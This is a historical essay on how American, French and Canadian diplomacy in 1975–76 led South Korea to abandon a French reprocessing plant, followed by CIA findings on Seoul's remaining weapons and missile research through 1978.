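Congress gave the campaign its main threat. South Korea was buying a second American reactor, Kori-2, from Westinghouse and needed Export-Import Bank financing for it. The planning papers attached to *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, an August 1975 memorandum to Kissinger from Habib, George Vest and Lord, list a $132 million loan and $117 million in credits and guarantees, for a total of $249 million. Han gives the total as $275 million.

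Thomas Rees, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for the bank, wrote to the bank's chairman on 24 June. He wanted South Korea to commit not to acquire a reprocessing plant "under her exclusive control." Without that commitment, he expected to find the financing "most inadvisable." The Senate Banking Committee had similar concerns. The State Department had warned Sneider in an earlier cable that events would force the issue "whether we like it or not," and gave the congressional opposition as its example. American diplomats could therefore truthfully tell Seoul that the financing was at risk without saying that the administration would withhold it.

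### Kissinger's hesitation

On 2 July Ingersoll, the deputy secretary of state, sent the White House a plan that the State and Defense Departments, the CIA and the arms control and energy research agencies had cleared. Sneider would warn Seoul that the plant could endanger American nuclear assistance, ask it not to proceed, and offer support for a shared regional plant instead. The planners had considered relying only on the US veto over reprocessing American fuel, but that would not have stopped construction, and Seoul might have found other fuel to reprocess. They had also considered demanding that South Korea give up national reprocessing for good, with a threat to oppose further reactor sales, but thought this unnecessary for the time being and possibly counterproductive.

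From the outset, the American officials who designed the campaign saw a "good possibility" that Seoul would drop the plant, but they expected Park to continue his weapons program anyway, "probably on a more covert and delayed basis."

Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council staff set out the plan for Kissinger on 8 July. In a later memorandum they gave him two options without recommending either. He could continue the effort to stop the purchase, or drop it and rely on the NPT, IAEA safeguards and the rules that nuclear suppliers were negotiating. As Burr recounts, they complained that the State Department had not dealt with South Korea's desire for long-term nuclear guarantees "and our inability to provide them." Even if Washington stopped the plant, they wrote, the basic incentives to build a bomb would remain. They also noted that France and West Germany wanted looser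 rules on reprocessing exports than the United States meant to impose on South Korea.

Kissinger did not accept the State Department's recommendation. Habib and colleagues guessed that he saw it as "undue pressure on an already uncertain ally," and Saigon had fallen only in April. The History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* suggests that he may at first have doubted that Seoul was planning a weapons program. Both explanations could be true, but neither comes from Kissinger.

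In August Habib and his colleagues tried again, now arguing that the plant itself endangered the alliance. They wrote that if South Korea kept promising not to build weapons while working on them, American governments would struggle to defend the security relationship at home. This time Kissinger approved. By then France and Canada had raised no objection, Congress had made its position clear and Seoul had accepted the veto over American fuel.

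Sneider's instructions were still mild. He was to express serious concern about the plant and warn that Congress would probably reject the Kori-2 loan. According to the July draft of the cable, Washington wanted to be "non-committal" about anything else it might do. The drafters also offered only a weak assurance, writing that they "would hope" that Congress could approve the loan if Seoul canceled the plant.

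### Two refusals

Sneider first met Choi Hyung-sup, the minister of science and technology, who expressed surprise and called the plant a "learning tool." Officials of the atomic energy institute were more resentful. They described the plant as a training facility, said they would accept nothing less than the kind of laboratory they had bought from France, and questioned whether Washington could bar South Korea from a legitimate part of the nuclear business.

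By 4 September Sneider had become less firm. In a State Department cable that day, he reported that the deputy prime minister, "as sound and accurate a weathervane as one can find here," had warned that more pressure would probably lead to a very serious confrontation with Park. Senior officials were so afraid of Park's reaction that nobody had yet told him about the American request. Sneider wrote that the South Koreans were flirting with the first stages of a nuclear capability but were a long way from getting one, and that the United States could monitor the plant and would have other chances to interfere. He asked permission to wait for the official reply and then look for a compromise, which would also give him "some ammunition" against critics in Congress.

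On 8 September, Lho Shin-yong, the acting foreign minister, replied that the plant was for study and research, and that South Korea could not cancel it and keep its credibility with France. Sneider told him that Seoul was "now jeopardizing" the Kori-2 loan and possibly future American support for its nuclear energy program. Afterwards, Sneider concluded that Washington might have to "exert maximum leverage" in a direct confrontation with Park, which a few days earlier he had hoped to avoid.

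South Korean officials tried to ease American concerns by offering inspections, telling Sneider that American technicians could have unlimited access. Myron Kratzer, the acting head of the State Department's science bureau, told a visiting Korean official that this would not help because Washington's basic concern was a "plutonium facility physically present" in South Korea, not how well safeguards worked. That position was consistent, since inspectors who report a diversion of plutonium have no power to prevent it.

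When Ingersoll confronted Ambassador Hahm in October with the plant's possible plutonium output, Hahm conceded that cancellation "might be necessary" if Washington insisted. His government was not yet willing to cancel, and on 23 October Lho told Sneider that doing so would be impossible "at this stage." Lho expected the Americans to find a way to keep working with South Korea on nuclear energy, but Sneider said he had serious doubts.

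### The complaint about Japan

At nearly every meeting, the South Koreans asked why Japan could have a reprocessing plant and they could not. Japan was buying a much larger plant from France than the one South Korea wanted, and it would not ratify the NPT until 1976, while South Korea had already done so. Choi Hyung-sup concluded that Washington did not trust his country. Yoon (2008), *Park Sought to Develop Nuclear Weapons*, cites Korean foreign ministry files in which Seoul raised the same question after Sneider repeated the American demand on 25 September. Sneider told Washington that the difference in treatment "clearly sticks in Korea's craw."

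American officials gave three reasons for treating Japan differently. Japan had made its plans years earlier, when experts were more optimistic about reprocessing. It also had a much bigger nuclear power program. Finally, the strategic situation was different because Japan "was not on the DMZ," as Sneider told Lho, and because China, the Soviet Union and North Korea would all react to a plant on the Korean peninsula.

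The first answer, that Japan had planned its plant earlier, was weak because early planning does not make plutonium safer. The second explained why Japan might need reprocessing, but not why a small Korean plant was dangerous. The argument from geography had some merit, but it meant that Seoul had to accept tighter limits because it faced more enemies. The Americans' best reason was that a Korean military laboratory was designing a warhead, but they were reluctant to reveal the intelligence behind that claim.

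Seoul was right that it was being treated unequally. Habib and Lord counted about fifteen states without nuclear weapons that had small reprocessing facilities or intended to get them. Kratzer's bureau questioned how far Washington could legitimately push an NPT member to give up a small plant that looked compatible with peaceful aims. It was also less certain than the rest of the department that Park had firmly decided to acquire a weapon. The department's intelligence bureau replied that he was pursuing either a bomb or the ability to make one on short notice, and the East Asia bureau added that he needed the plant either way. That is the better argument for stopping the plant, and it does not depend on knowing which he intended. But it does not answer Kratzer's question about legitimacy, since the treaty allows members to reprocess.

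### The offer of a multinational plant

To soften the demand, Washington offered to support a reprocessing plant that several East Asian countries would share. South Korean officials had already raised the idea. According to a State Department cable, Yun Young-ku, the president of the atomic energy institute, argued for a pilot plant in a meeting with American diplomats by linking it to a commercial regional plant. South Korea hoped to help run the regional plant from the 1980s, and Yun wanted it to be in South Korea.

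The July paper shows that American officials expected to be satisfied with a multinational reprocessing plant only if it was outside South Korea. They chose not to say so yet, and Sneider's instructions described the location as a matter for study. Hahm proposed that the French plant could be part of a multinational scheme from the beginning, but Ingersoll's side replied that the region would learn nothing it needed to know from such a small plant.

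The proposed regional plant had no site, owner or budget, and it depended on Japan. A visiting Korean official said that Tokyo's interest had cooled after a change of science minister. When the State Department briefed a Japanese diplomat in November, American officials cited Seoul's complaint about discrimination as a reason for Japan to support a regional plant. The diplomat seemed surprised to hear that South Korea might be seeking a weapon, and said this would be a serious problem for Japan. The United States was offering Seoul a share in the regional plant in exchange for giving up a plant it had already ordered, although American officials believed South Korea would have no commercial need for reprocessing in the foreseeable future.

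Washington was also willing to train Korean engineers, provide enrichment and reprocessing services, and help South Korea make its own low-enriched reactor fuel, which would reduce its reliance on foreign factories without producing plutonium. It did not offer a long-term nuclear guarantee, which Lodal and Elliott thought Park wanted most.

### Park's choice in numbers

Habib and his colleagues estimated that canceling the French contract would cost Seoul "conceivably a few million dollars" and concluded that this would not be a major issue. If the cost were $5 million, the Kori-2 package would be about fifty times as large.

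This comparison exaggerates the American leverage. The $249 million was credit that South Korea would have had to repay, so its loss was the difference between the American terms and those of the next-best lender. If it repaid the money evenly over fifteen years, its debt would average about $125 million, and each extra percentage point of interest would cost about $19 million in total. A lender charging three points more would therefore cost Seoul about $56 million, which is eleven times the cancellation fee but far less than $249 million. French companies were already discussing reactor sales with South Korean officials.

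The chance of punishment matters as much as its size. Let *L* be the loss that Washington threatened, *p* the chance that it would follow if Park kept the plant, and *q* the chance that it would follow even if he canceled. Let *B* be the value of the inducements, *V* the value of the plant to him and *C* the cancellation fee. Canceling pays if:

(*p* − *q*) × *L* + *B* > *V* + *C*

This example sets *L* at $56 million and *C* at $5 million, and ignores the inducements. If Park thought the United States was 90 percent likely to carry out its threat if he defied it and 10 percent likely to do so if he complied, he should cancel unless the plant was worth more than about $40 million to him. If he suspected a bluff and doubted that Congress would approve the loan, he might put those chances at 40 and 20 percent. He should then keep the plant if it was worth more than about $6 million to him.

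These figures are invented, but they show how a threat that American officials thought overwhelming could fail to persuade South Korea. The CIA-led study had estimated that even a small weapons program would cost about $200 million over a decade. A leader willing to spend that much might well have valued the plant at more than either threshold. To change his mind, Washington had to threaten a greater loss or make the threat more believable.

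### The options paper of November 1975

By November the State Department feared that Seoul would soon complete its negotiations with the French and perhaps buy French reactors as well. On 18 November Habib and Lord told Kissinger that the South Koreans seemed to expect the United States to back down eventually and provide the loans. Both officials saw "an element of bluff" in Seoul's position.

Their paper first considered accepting the plant under special limits. The United States would have the right to enter it at any time and to buy its plutonium, which South Korea could get back only as finished fuel rods. The drafters recalled that under a similar arrangement at Dimona, the Israeli reactor, Israel had restricted American inspections so much that Washington gave them up rather than remain associated with the site. They also feared that Park could later renounce the limits, and that American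 troops would have to stay indefinitely in return for his restraint.

Sneider had recommended asking Park for a delay of two or three years, while indicating that Washington understood his interest in an eventual weapons option. He thought this would let Park retreat without humiliation and would address his security fears. Habib and Lord rejected the proposal. They argued that the United States would seem to be approving a Korean bomb, against the spirit of the NPT if not its letter, and would expose itself to "blackmail" whenever it wanted to withdraw troops. They preferred to keep a five-year delay in reserve, without mentioning weapons.

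They asked Kissinger to strengthen American opposition and seek Canadian and French help. In August, Sneider had been told to warn that Congress would probably refuse the Kori-2 credits. His new talking points threatened that the administration itself "would have to withdraw" its request for them if Seoul went ahead. Seoul could no longer hope that a friendly administration would persuade Congress to approve the credits.

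The bureaus disagreed about whom to approach. The East Asia bureau wanted to begin with the prime minister, so that Park could reverse himself without having refused the Americans in person. The politico-military bureau replied that this had failed twice, and that Park probably took being bypassed as a sign that Washington did not care enough to confront him. On 2 December, during President Gerald Ford's visit to China, Kissinger approved the stronger approach, beginning with the prime minister and going to Park if necessary. He put off a decision on the five-year delay.

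### How far the threats reached the alliance

American language about the credits hardened between August and November, while its references to the alliance remained indirect:

| Occasion | Kori-2 credits | Other nuclear cooperation | Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for Sneider, August | Congress would probably refuse them | The plant could "impair" it | No threat; the plant might look "destabilizing" |
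| Sneider to Lho, 8 September | Seoul was "now jeopardizing" them | Future support was also at risk | Burr's summary has none |
| Talking points, 18 November | The administration would withdraw its request | The plant "could seriously affect" it | A belief that Seoul could separate plutonium "could seriously affect" political and security relations |

Habib and Lord told Kissinger that their approach involved no "threats to our political and security relationship." They also ruled out breaking the fuel contracts for the Kori reactors or ending private nuclear trade. The talking points' sentence about security relations was a warning about what might happen and did not commit the United States to do anything.

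But the officials knew how Seoul would interpret such a sentence. In the same paper, they suggested that Park might accept a delay rather than risk "a premature disruption of the US security commitment." Hahm had already warned his government that the French contract endangered the wider relationship with the United States. Park had seen one American division leave and did not need to be told that damaging the security relationship could lead to further withdrawals.

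Later in December the State Department went a little further. In a telegram about the talks, it said the basic question was whether South Korea would risk both the American offer and the two countries' "mutuality of interest." The phrase covers much more than reactors, but it does not mention troops or the defense treaty.

The instructions of August and November contain a direct threat to the credits, a firm warning about nuclear cooperation and a hint about the alliance. They do not support Hayes and Moon's claim that Washington threatened to rupture the security alliance. American officials may have been blunter in person. Burr noted in 2017 that records of some important meetings, including part of Schlesinger's talk with Park in August 1975, remained closed.

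### The cancellation

Sneider saw the prime minister on 8 December. The next day Habib, who was visiting Seoul, met Park and then brought up the plant with Park's chief secretary, Kim Chong-yom. According to the State Department's *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1975), Habib stressed how much the issue mattered to Washington, and Kim promised to consider the American position very carefully. This approach fitted the East Asia bureau's plan to let Park change course without arguing with him. Ingersoll called in Hahm in Washington to reinforce the message, as the State Department's *Korean Reprocessing* (1975) records.

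The South Koreans began to ask what they would get in return. In its later December telegram, the State Department answered that if Park canceled, Washington would start consultations quickly and actively explore commercial fuel fabrication in South Korea. The department would not yet settle the details.

On 14 January 1976 Nam Duck-woo, the deputy prime minister, met Sneider to discuss economic matters and soon raised the subject of the reprocessing plant. He said his government had come "a long way" toward reversing its position and that the science minister now recognized that national reprocessing was too expensive. But Seoul still needed assurances about what the United States would do in return, and Nam expected more than one round of talks before a final decision. He urged the Americans not to push too fast. Sneider replied that a delegation due from Washington later that month should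 give Seoul enough reason to cancel immediately. He said the simplest course was to end the French contract as soon as possible, which would open the way to American cooperation. The cable, the State Department's *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1976), fits the view of Choi and Lee that Seoul was holding out for compensation. By this stage the two sides were arguing about which of them should commit first.

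Seoul canceled the purchase that month but still denied ever having had a military purpose. Kissinger later agreed with Allan MacEachen, Canada's foreign minister, that their governments had delivered a "knockout blow" to South Korea's nuclear plans. But the request in Sneider's talking points had covered only reprocessing and the related plutonium projects under the French contract, not the teams designing warheads and missiles at the Agency for Defense Development.

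## How France and Canada closed the supply

Supplier control means exporters refuse to sell a country what it needs for a weapon. In the mid-1970s, South Korea could not build a reprocessing plant or a heavy-water reactor on its own, so a refusal by France and Canada would have held Park back even if he had ignored every American threat.

American pressure on Seoul alone could also have made matters worse. Habib and Lord told Kissinger that the United States had less leverage the more South Korea could buy elsewhere, and they warned in their options paper that withholding the Kori-2 credits might push Seoul toward French reactors. The State Department thought French sales could displace two reactors that American companies hoped to sell later, and perhaps Kori-2 too. American manufacturers had recently lost the Brazilian market, partly because of Washington's strict export terms. A French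 reactor would also have given Seoul used fuel over which neither the United States nor Canada had a veto.

### The French contract

In January 1972, according to Choi and Lee, South Korea approached two American companies, Skelly Oil and Nuclear Fuel Services, and Mitsubishi Oil of Japan about reprocessing technology, but American opposition discouraged the effort. South Korea then turned to France, and in May its science minister began talks with the French atomic energy commission, the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), which did both military and civilian work. France had its own nuclear weapons and did not belong to the NPT.

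The two sides exchanged a memorandum in October 1974 under which the CEA would supply technology and facilities for making fuel rods and for reprocessing. It was not legally binding, though Seoul treated it as equivalent to a treaty. Choi and Lee suggest that the CEA chose this form because of France's relations with the United States and the political divisions in Paris.

On 12 April 1975 South Korea signed the contract for the plant with Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles (SGN), a French engineering company. The IAEA's governing board took up the safeguards agreement in July and approved it in September. In October SGN drew up a list of technicians and prepared to start the design, needing only the French government's authorization.

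Burr writes that France had reached its agreement with Seoul before India's nuclear test in May 1974. The memorandum came five months after the test, so he may mean an informal understanding. In November 1974 a French foreign ministry official told the Americans that the talks were still at an early stage, which understated how far the CEA had gone.

### Why Paris wanted Seoul to cancel

Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, who became president of France in May 1974, was less interested in the sale than the CEA was. Gaullists, followers of former president Charles de Gaulle, ran the CEA and believed France's nuclear industry should be independent of the United States. Exports helped pay for the CEA's work, and it was also negotiating with Pakistan and Iran. Giscard's prime minister, Jacques Chirac, supported the exports.

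Giscard wanted American help with France's own nuclear forces. The Ford administration approved further assistance with ballistic missiles in June 1975, but Congress still had to clear it. France repeated its request for missile technology in October. In November it asked about a CDC 7600, a large American computer, and technical advice on improving its delivery vehicles.

Canceling the Korean contract at Washington's request would have angered the Gaullists and damaged France's reputation as a supplier. Giscard therefore delayed his decision and, according to Choi and Lee, asked Ford to make Seoul cancel, so that France could stop the sale without breaking its word. Bertrand Goldschmidt, the French representative on the IAEA board, told American officials that there "wasn't much money in reprocessing sales." According to Burr, he said France would not object to a cancellation if Saint-Gobain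 recovered its termination costs.

American officials disagreed about whether to ask France to cancel the contract. The State Department's East Asia bureau favored a low-key request, since Washington had already asked South Korea to cancel. The European and politico-military bureaus thought an explicit request would fail and might harm relations with Paris. Kissinger approved a plan to keep France informed and stress that it was important not to start work early.

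Lord and Miller (1975) supplied the talking points on 4 December in *Your Meetings with the French and Canadian Ambassadors on Korean Reprocessing*. The French ambassador was to be told that the United States had concluded that South Korea had a secret program to develop a future nuclear weapons capability. If he asked whether Washington wanted France to cancel, the reply was to be that the United States would welcome France reaching a similar judgment "in its own interests."

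In the same talking points, American officials assured France that their objections had nothing to do with reactors or fuel. They chose not to tell France of a concern they included in the version for the Canadian ambassador, that French reactors could in time let Seoul evade the American and Canadian vetoes.

The State Department's science bureau still doubted that Park had firmly decided on a weapon. It thought the talking points overstated what Washington knew about the Korean program and proposed adding a qualification. It also pointed out that Washington had not given such a definite account to Congress or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licensed nuclear exports. The bureau believed both would want to suspend all nuclear cooperation with South Korea if they saw the talking points. The other bureaus replied that the qualification would make a firm conclusion look uncertain and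 weaken the approach to the two allies. The intelligence bureau considered both wordings accurate.

About a week later, the deputy head of South Korea's atomic energy institute met an SGN representative in Japan and asked why the project was late. The representative said Giscard was withholding authorization because he feared South Korea's purposes were not entirely peaceful. The American message may have strengthened that fear, but the delay had begun before it. Seoul followed SGN's advice and assured France that its intentions were peaceful, but Giscard still did not authorize the work.

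The SGN conversation, which Choi and Lee take from a letter in the science minister's papers, is strong evidence that Seoul knew of France's reluctance before it gave up the plant. Their account of Giscard's motives is less convincing. They argue that the prospect of American strategic help brought him closer to Washington's position, and they show that his government was seeking that help while it held up the plant. But the timing alone does not prove that he delayed the plant in exchange for the help. He also had a simpler reason to hesitate, since India had just shown that a buyer could use a civilian reactor to make a nuclear explosive.

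### Canada before and after India's test

Canada was at first an eager seller. The president of Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), the state company that sold the CANDU power reactor, visited Seoul in April 1973. Shaul Eisenberg, a broker with many contacts in the South Korean government, arranged the trip. It later emerged that AECL had paid him a commission of $18 million. That August, the Canadian ambassador, Ross Campbell, told South Korean officials that Canada wanted to sell the CANDU and the NRX research reactor as one package. When he asked about the NPT, the acting foreign minister replied that South Korea had no immediate plans to ratify it, and Canada did not insist, according to Jang (2017), in *Bringing Seoul into the Nonproliferation Regime*.

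By early May 1974 Canada and South Korea had almost finished their nuclear cooperation agreement. On 18 May India exploded a device containing plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor. For a few days Ottawa still wanted to sign as soon as possible. On 10 June, however, Ambassador John Stiles brought the South Koreans stricter terms. Canada's controls would now cover all later generations of nuclear material, including plutonium made in Canadian fuel and any material produced with that plutonium. Stiles added informally that without these changes Canada would find it hard to grant a loan of about 570 million Canadian dollars.

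South Korea's atomic energy institute called the demand unprecedented and wanted its research facilities left out. The foreign ministry argued that Seoul had no real choice, and the cabinet approved the agreement on 19 July. In August the Canadian government began to hesitate. Canadian newspapers were accusing it of helping Park get a bomb, and South Korea's defense minister had told the National Assembly, without elaborating, that his ministry was developing "new weapons."

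A policy review sent to the Canadian cabinet in November recommended considering an end to the reactor negotiations. Two days later South Korea's foreign minister, Kim Dong-jo, told his Canadian counterpart, Allan MacEachen, that he might ask his government to ratify the NPT if this were a precondition for the CANDU. Canadian ministers feared losing the sale to the United States if they pushed too hard. On 12 December they decided to require only the cooperation agreement. A week later they concluded that it was too late to back out of the sale, but added NPT ratification as a condition.

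Canada separated the NRX research reactor from the CANDU sale after India's nuclear test. Choi and Lee say that Canada ended the NRX talks at American request, while Jang presents the change as Canada's own response to India. The documents in Burr support Jang's view that the reluctance began in Canada, though American encouragement may have settled the matter. Stiles told Sneider in the fall of 1974 that Canada hesitated to sell a research reactor because the buyer might divert its plutonium. Sneider then suggested that Washington use its influence to make sure that Canada refused.

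Stiles nevertheless told Seoul in January 1975 that Canada was "willing to discuss" an NRX once South Korea had ratified the NPT. Jang thinks this was probably an empty promise, because Ottawa had just announced tighter export rules. The South Koreans took it seriously enough to ask for both reactors.

### Who brought South Korea into the NPT

South Korea signed the NPT in July 1968 but waited almost seven years to ratify it. Historians date the ratification to either March or April 1975 because the National Assembly approved the treaty on 19 March, but the government deposited the instrument of ratification with the United States on 23 April, when South Korea became a party.

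Many historians have credited American pressure. Jang argues that Canada's reactor sale mattered more, and her case depends on the order of events in early 1975:

| Date | Canada and South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | Stiles says Canada will reconsider the CANDU sale if Seoul refuses to ratify | |
| 23–24 January | South Korean ministries recommend ratification | The State Department tells Canada that it has not made ratification a condition of any dealings with Seoul |
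| 26 February | A Canadian diplomat reports that Seoul has decided to ratify | Sneider again urges ratification |
| 4 March | | Washington instructs its embassy to press for ratification |
| 7 March | Park approves ratification | A senator introduces a resolution to defer the Kori-2 loan |
| 19 March | The National Assembly ratifies | |

By late February, South Korea's prime minister, Kim Jong-pil, had also approved the recommendation. It then needed only Park's approval before going to the Assembly, which he controlled.

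Jang shows that members of Congress introduced resolutions calling for a delay in the Kori-2 loan, in the Senate on 7 March and in the House on 10 March, but did not pass them then. Several earlier accounts say that Congress passed a resolution on 10 March and that this persuaded Park. Noon in Washington on 7 March was 2 a.m. on 8 March in Seoul, and the South Korean foreign ministry told Sneider of Park's decision that morning. South Korean ministries had been preparing the decision since January, so the resolutions cannot have caused it.

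Jang's evidence against a wider American influence is weaker. The State Department told the Canadians in January that it had made clear to South Korean officials several times over the previous year or two that it hoped for ratification. Washington had attached no penalty to the request, but officials in Seoul could guess that refusing might cause trouble over American loans. Jang also dates the American intelligence assessment of the weapons program to late February, but the CIA-led study is dated 24 January. Washington therefore knew about the program somewhat earlier than she implies, though she is right that it ordered a determined effort on ratification only in March.

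Some of the testimony for Canada's influence comes from Canadians with a reason to claim credit. In December 1975, while the reactor sale was under attack, MacEachen told a parliamentary committee that South Korea had ratified "certainly at our suggestion or at our urging." But South Korean records support him, showing that the ministries met on 23 January specifically to discuss the Canadian demand.

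One of their recommendations complicates Jang's argument. They advised Park to take the steps needed to ratify the NPT and conclude the Canadian agreement whether or not the heavy-water reactors went ahead. A foreign ministry official had warned at the meeting that other countries might otherwise become more suspicious of South Korea's nuclear plans. Canada's ultimatum explains why Seoul acted in early 1975 after years of delay, but by then at least some officials thought ratification worthwhile even without the reactors.

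Park kept pursuing plutonium despite ratification. His government signed the SGN contract 24 days after the Assembly's vote and 11 days before it deposited the instrument of ratification.

### Canada's second condition

In the summer of 1975 the French plant put the CANDU sale at risk. Canadian opposition politicians argued that South Korea could use the plant only to make weapons-grade plutonium, and Ottawa told Stiles to ask Seoul why it was buying one. According to *US Department of State Cable, ROKG/Canadian Negotiations on Nuclear Energy* (1975), Stiles said an inadequate explanation could lead Canada to cancel the reactor. Sneider thought this was a good time for Washington to press for cancellation of the French contract, since the Canadians had taken the lead.

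By then Canada had obtained a veto over reprocessing fuel from its reactors. In their account of late 1974 and early 1975, Choi and Lee write that Canada also made the CANDU sale conditional on cancellation of the French contract. That date seems too early, because Habib and Lord wrote in November 1975 that the Canadians had not yet directly asked Seoul to cancel. The American talking points of 4 December included a request that Canada do so and a suggestion to use reactor sales or credits as leverage.

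By mid-January 1976, Nam Duck-woo, the deputy prime minister, was complaining to Sneider that the Canadians, who had not pressed strongly about the French plant at first, were now much more concerned about it. According to a State Department cable, the deadline for signing the Canadian agreement was 26 January, and the American delegation that was to discuss compensation would arrive only on the 22nd. Nam doubted that his government could cancel the French contract in four days. The deadline meant that Seoul could lose the CANDU if it bargained too long with Washington.

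South Korea signed the Canadian agreement on 26 January. According to The Korea Times (2008), which drew on South Korean diplomatic files, Seoul had first declared that it was indefinitely postponing the import of the reprocessing facilities. Calling this a postponement rather than a cancellation let Seoul avoid admitting that its critics had been right about the plant.

### What the suppliers' talks added

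The United States could not cite any agreed rule against the French sale. After India's test, it began consulting the Soviet Union, Britain, France, Canada, West Germany and Japan about limits on sensitive nuclear exports. These talks produced the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting states agree on common conditions for nuclear sales. The members had no shared ground rules until the fall of 1975, months after South Korea signed with SGN.

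At a meeting in September, Canada wanted every supplier to demand full-scope safeguards, meaning IAEA inspection of all the buyer's nuclear facilities. France proposed requiring inspection only of sensitive facilities and technology. The dispute mattered most for buyers outside the NPT, such as Pakistan. South Korea had already accepted inspection of all its nuclear material by joining the treaty, so even the stricter Canadian rule would have allowed the French plant.

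The seven governments agreed to use "special restraint" in selling items such as reprocessing plants, and to encourage multinational plants instead, particularly in unstable regions. France and West Germany would not accept a complete ban, and each government still had to judge its own exports. Habib and Lord acknowledged that suppliers could say the new policy applied only to future sales, and they expected Pakistan to obtain a reprocessing plant as Brazil had. The understanding gave Giscard a respectable reason to stop the sale to South Korea, but it could not have forced him to.

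France gave up a contract that Goldschmidt had described as worth little, and remained free to sell reactors to South Korea. The United States kept Kori-2 for Westinghouse but had to hold further talks with Seoul about nuclear assistance. Canada lost the NRX sale but kept the far larger CANDU sale. Its terms banned explosive devices of any kind and required Canada's consent to reprocess any generation of fuel. Jang cites a judgment that these were the strictest safeguards in any such agreement up to that time. Canada signed a less strict agreement with Argentina a few days later.

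## What was suspended and what continued after 1976

South Korea's warhead and missile teams kept working after Seoul dropped the French plant in January 1976. Over the next sixteen years the country cut back its nuclear effort in several steps, some of which would have been much easier for a later government to reverse than others.

A government that cancels a purchase loses a source of equipment but keeps its scientists and plans. If it suspends a program, it can restart the work as long as the team and its files survive. It can also keep the option of a bomb open by continuing research that has another use but would shorten the time needed to build one. Renouncing weapons means publicly promising not to have them, as South Korea did when it joined the NPT in April 1975. It did not suspend its weapons program until twenty months later, so the promise alone is poor evidence of what its laboratories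 were doing.

| Date | Step | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| January 1976 | Seoul gives up the French reprocessing plant | Canceled purchase |
| December 1976 | Park halts Project 890 | Suspended program |
| 1977 | A new fuel institute may test used fuel but not reprocess it | Option kept open, within limits |
| From September 1977 | The Agency for Defense Development (ADD) resumes missile work; former warhead designers study high explosives | Option kept open |
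| 1980–1982 | Chun Doo-hwan cuts back the research bodies and dismisses staff | Suspension made much harder to reverse |
| November 1991 | Seoul declares that it will not have nuclear weapons | Renunciation |
| February 1992 | Both Koreas give up weapons, reprocessing and enrichment | Renunciation of weapons and of the means to make them |

### The suspension of December 1976

According to Hayes and Moon's summary of a June 1978 CIA study, Park ended the talks with France in January 1976 but did not suspend Project 890, the secret weapons program, until December. The suspension covered the missile as well as the warheads. The program is often said to have ended in January.

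CIA analysts thought that ADD's poor results and the lack of any immediate need for a bomb had made Park much more willing to stop. Either condition could change, and Park kept the weapons researchers employed. By June 1978 the nuclear warhead designers were working on high explosives in ADD's Warheads Directorate, and the chemical weapons group was researching non-offensive agents. Park did tighten control over the research, however. He put his aide Oh Won-chol in charge of overhauling the nuclear programs, and Oh made the research institutes submit their plans for cabinet review. ADD, which had mismanaged its money, came under a bureau of the defense ministry.

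Park's government also founded the Korean Nuclear Fuel Development Institute in the month of the suspension, and it took over reprocessing from the atomic energy institute, KAERI. According to Han, its official purpose was to shift research from plutonium to making reactor fuel, converting uranium and testing used fuel. In 1977, at American insistence, Seoul told the institute to test used fuel rods but not to reprocess them. Both testing and the first stage of reprocessing involve cutting up used rods by remote control, so its staff could learn part of reprocessing without separating any plutonium.

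Han reports a suspicion that the institute was secretly developing both reprocessing and enrichment, but does not give the evidence for this. He says American and IAEA monitoring kept the institute from achieving anything meaningful. He also writes that the nuclear agreement with the United States banned both activities, which overstates the agreement's consent clause.

### What the CIA found in June 1978

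The CIA's analysts reported that a "careful search of all available information" had found no evidence that South Korea was designing or fabricating nuclear weapons, stockpiling plutonium or highly enriched uranium, or trying to acquire reprocessing or enrichment capabilities. They also explained why plutonium was now so hard to get. No foreign supplier would sell a reprocessing plant, so KAERI would have had to build one. The American and Canadian vetoes still applied to used reactor fuel, and secretly diverting even a few fuel assemblies carried a high risk of detection. South Korea could have avoided these obstacles only by building its own plutonium-producing reactor.

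The missile program was in much better shape. ADD had permission to resume work by September 1977, and three of the six directorates at its weapons center in Taejon were working on propulsion, aerodynamics and guidance. A separate group ran the test range at Anhung, reportedly under the cover name Anhung Meteorological Observation Center. Test firings of the modified Nike Hercules began in April 1978. The CIA believed that ADD did not intend to produce this missile and wanted to show, or "give the illusion of," an ability to build long-range missiles, so that Park would approve one with a range of 300 to 500 kilometers for about 1985.

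The analysts may have misjudged what would become of the missile. CSIS's *NHK-1*, an entry in a missile database, lists it as in service from 1978 to 1987, with a range of 180 kilometers and a 500-kilogram high-explosive warhead. At that range it could hit Pyongyang but not the more distant cities ADD had wanted to reach. Accounts differ on when Seoul agreed to limit its missiles to 180 kilometers. Hayes and Moon say that ADD agreed after the Americans objected to its purchases of missile technology in 1975 and 1976, while Han describes an agreement with the Carter administration after the successful test of September 1978. ADD may have first accepted the limit to get American technology, and the two governments may have later made it general. The limit stayed at 180 kilometers until 1999.

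Research on high explosives was harder to interpret, because high explosives are used in ordinary shells and warheads as well as in implosion bombs. Testing an implosion system requires very fast cameras, flash X-ray machines and oscilloscopes, because the implosion lasts only millionths of a second. South Korea had bought some of this equipment, and the CIA was "not certain where the equipment is installed." The analysts noted that skill with high explosives would help if Seoul resumed the weapons program.

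South Korea had also bought lasers that, in the CIA's view, "suggest the beginning of a limited laser isotope separation (LIS) program." This method uses a laser tuned to excite atoms or molecules containing uranium-235 but not those containing uranium-238, so that the two can be separated. The experiments fit in a laboratory. The CIA saw no South Korean interest in diffusion or centrifuges, the methods for making reactor fuel commercially. Hayes and Moon take this lack of interest as a sign that the lasers might have had a military purpose.

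Oddly, the same study reported no evidence of an attempt to acquire an enrichment capability. The analysts probably distinguished between buying lasers and trying to build something that could produce enriched uranium in quantity. Nautilus Institute's *The South Korean Laser Isotope Separation Experience*, a survey of the scientific literature, found that most of the country's research in the field was clearly for industry and medicine. But the same skills can be applied to uranium, and South Korean scientists enriched a small amount with lasers in 2000.

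Some of the CIA's negative findings are more reliable than others. A reprocessing plant is large and would have required foreign equipment, so the agency had a good chance of noticing one. Warhead design is much harder to detect, because a few physicists with a computer could have continued the calculations. The men who had done that work for Project 890 were still at ADD. The CIA's analysts reported that many planners at ADD, and some at KAERI and in the military, thought the country might eventually need nuclear weapons. The analysts judged that the government tolerated the continuing research because it kept options open "without translating into any kind of commitment to nuclear weapons."

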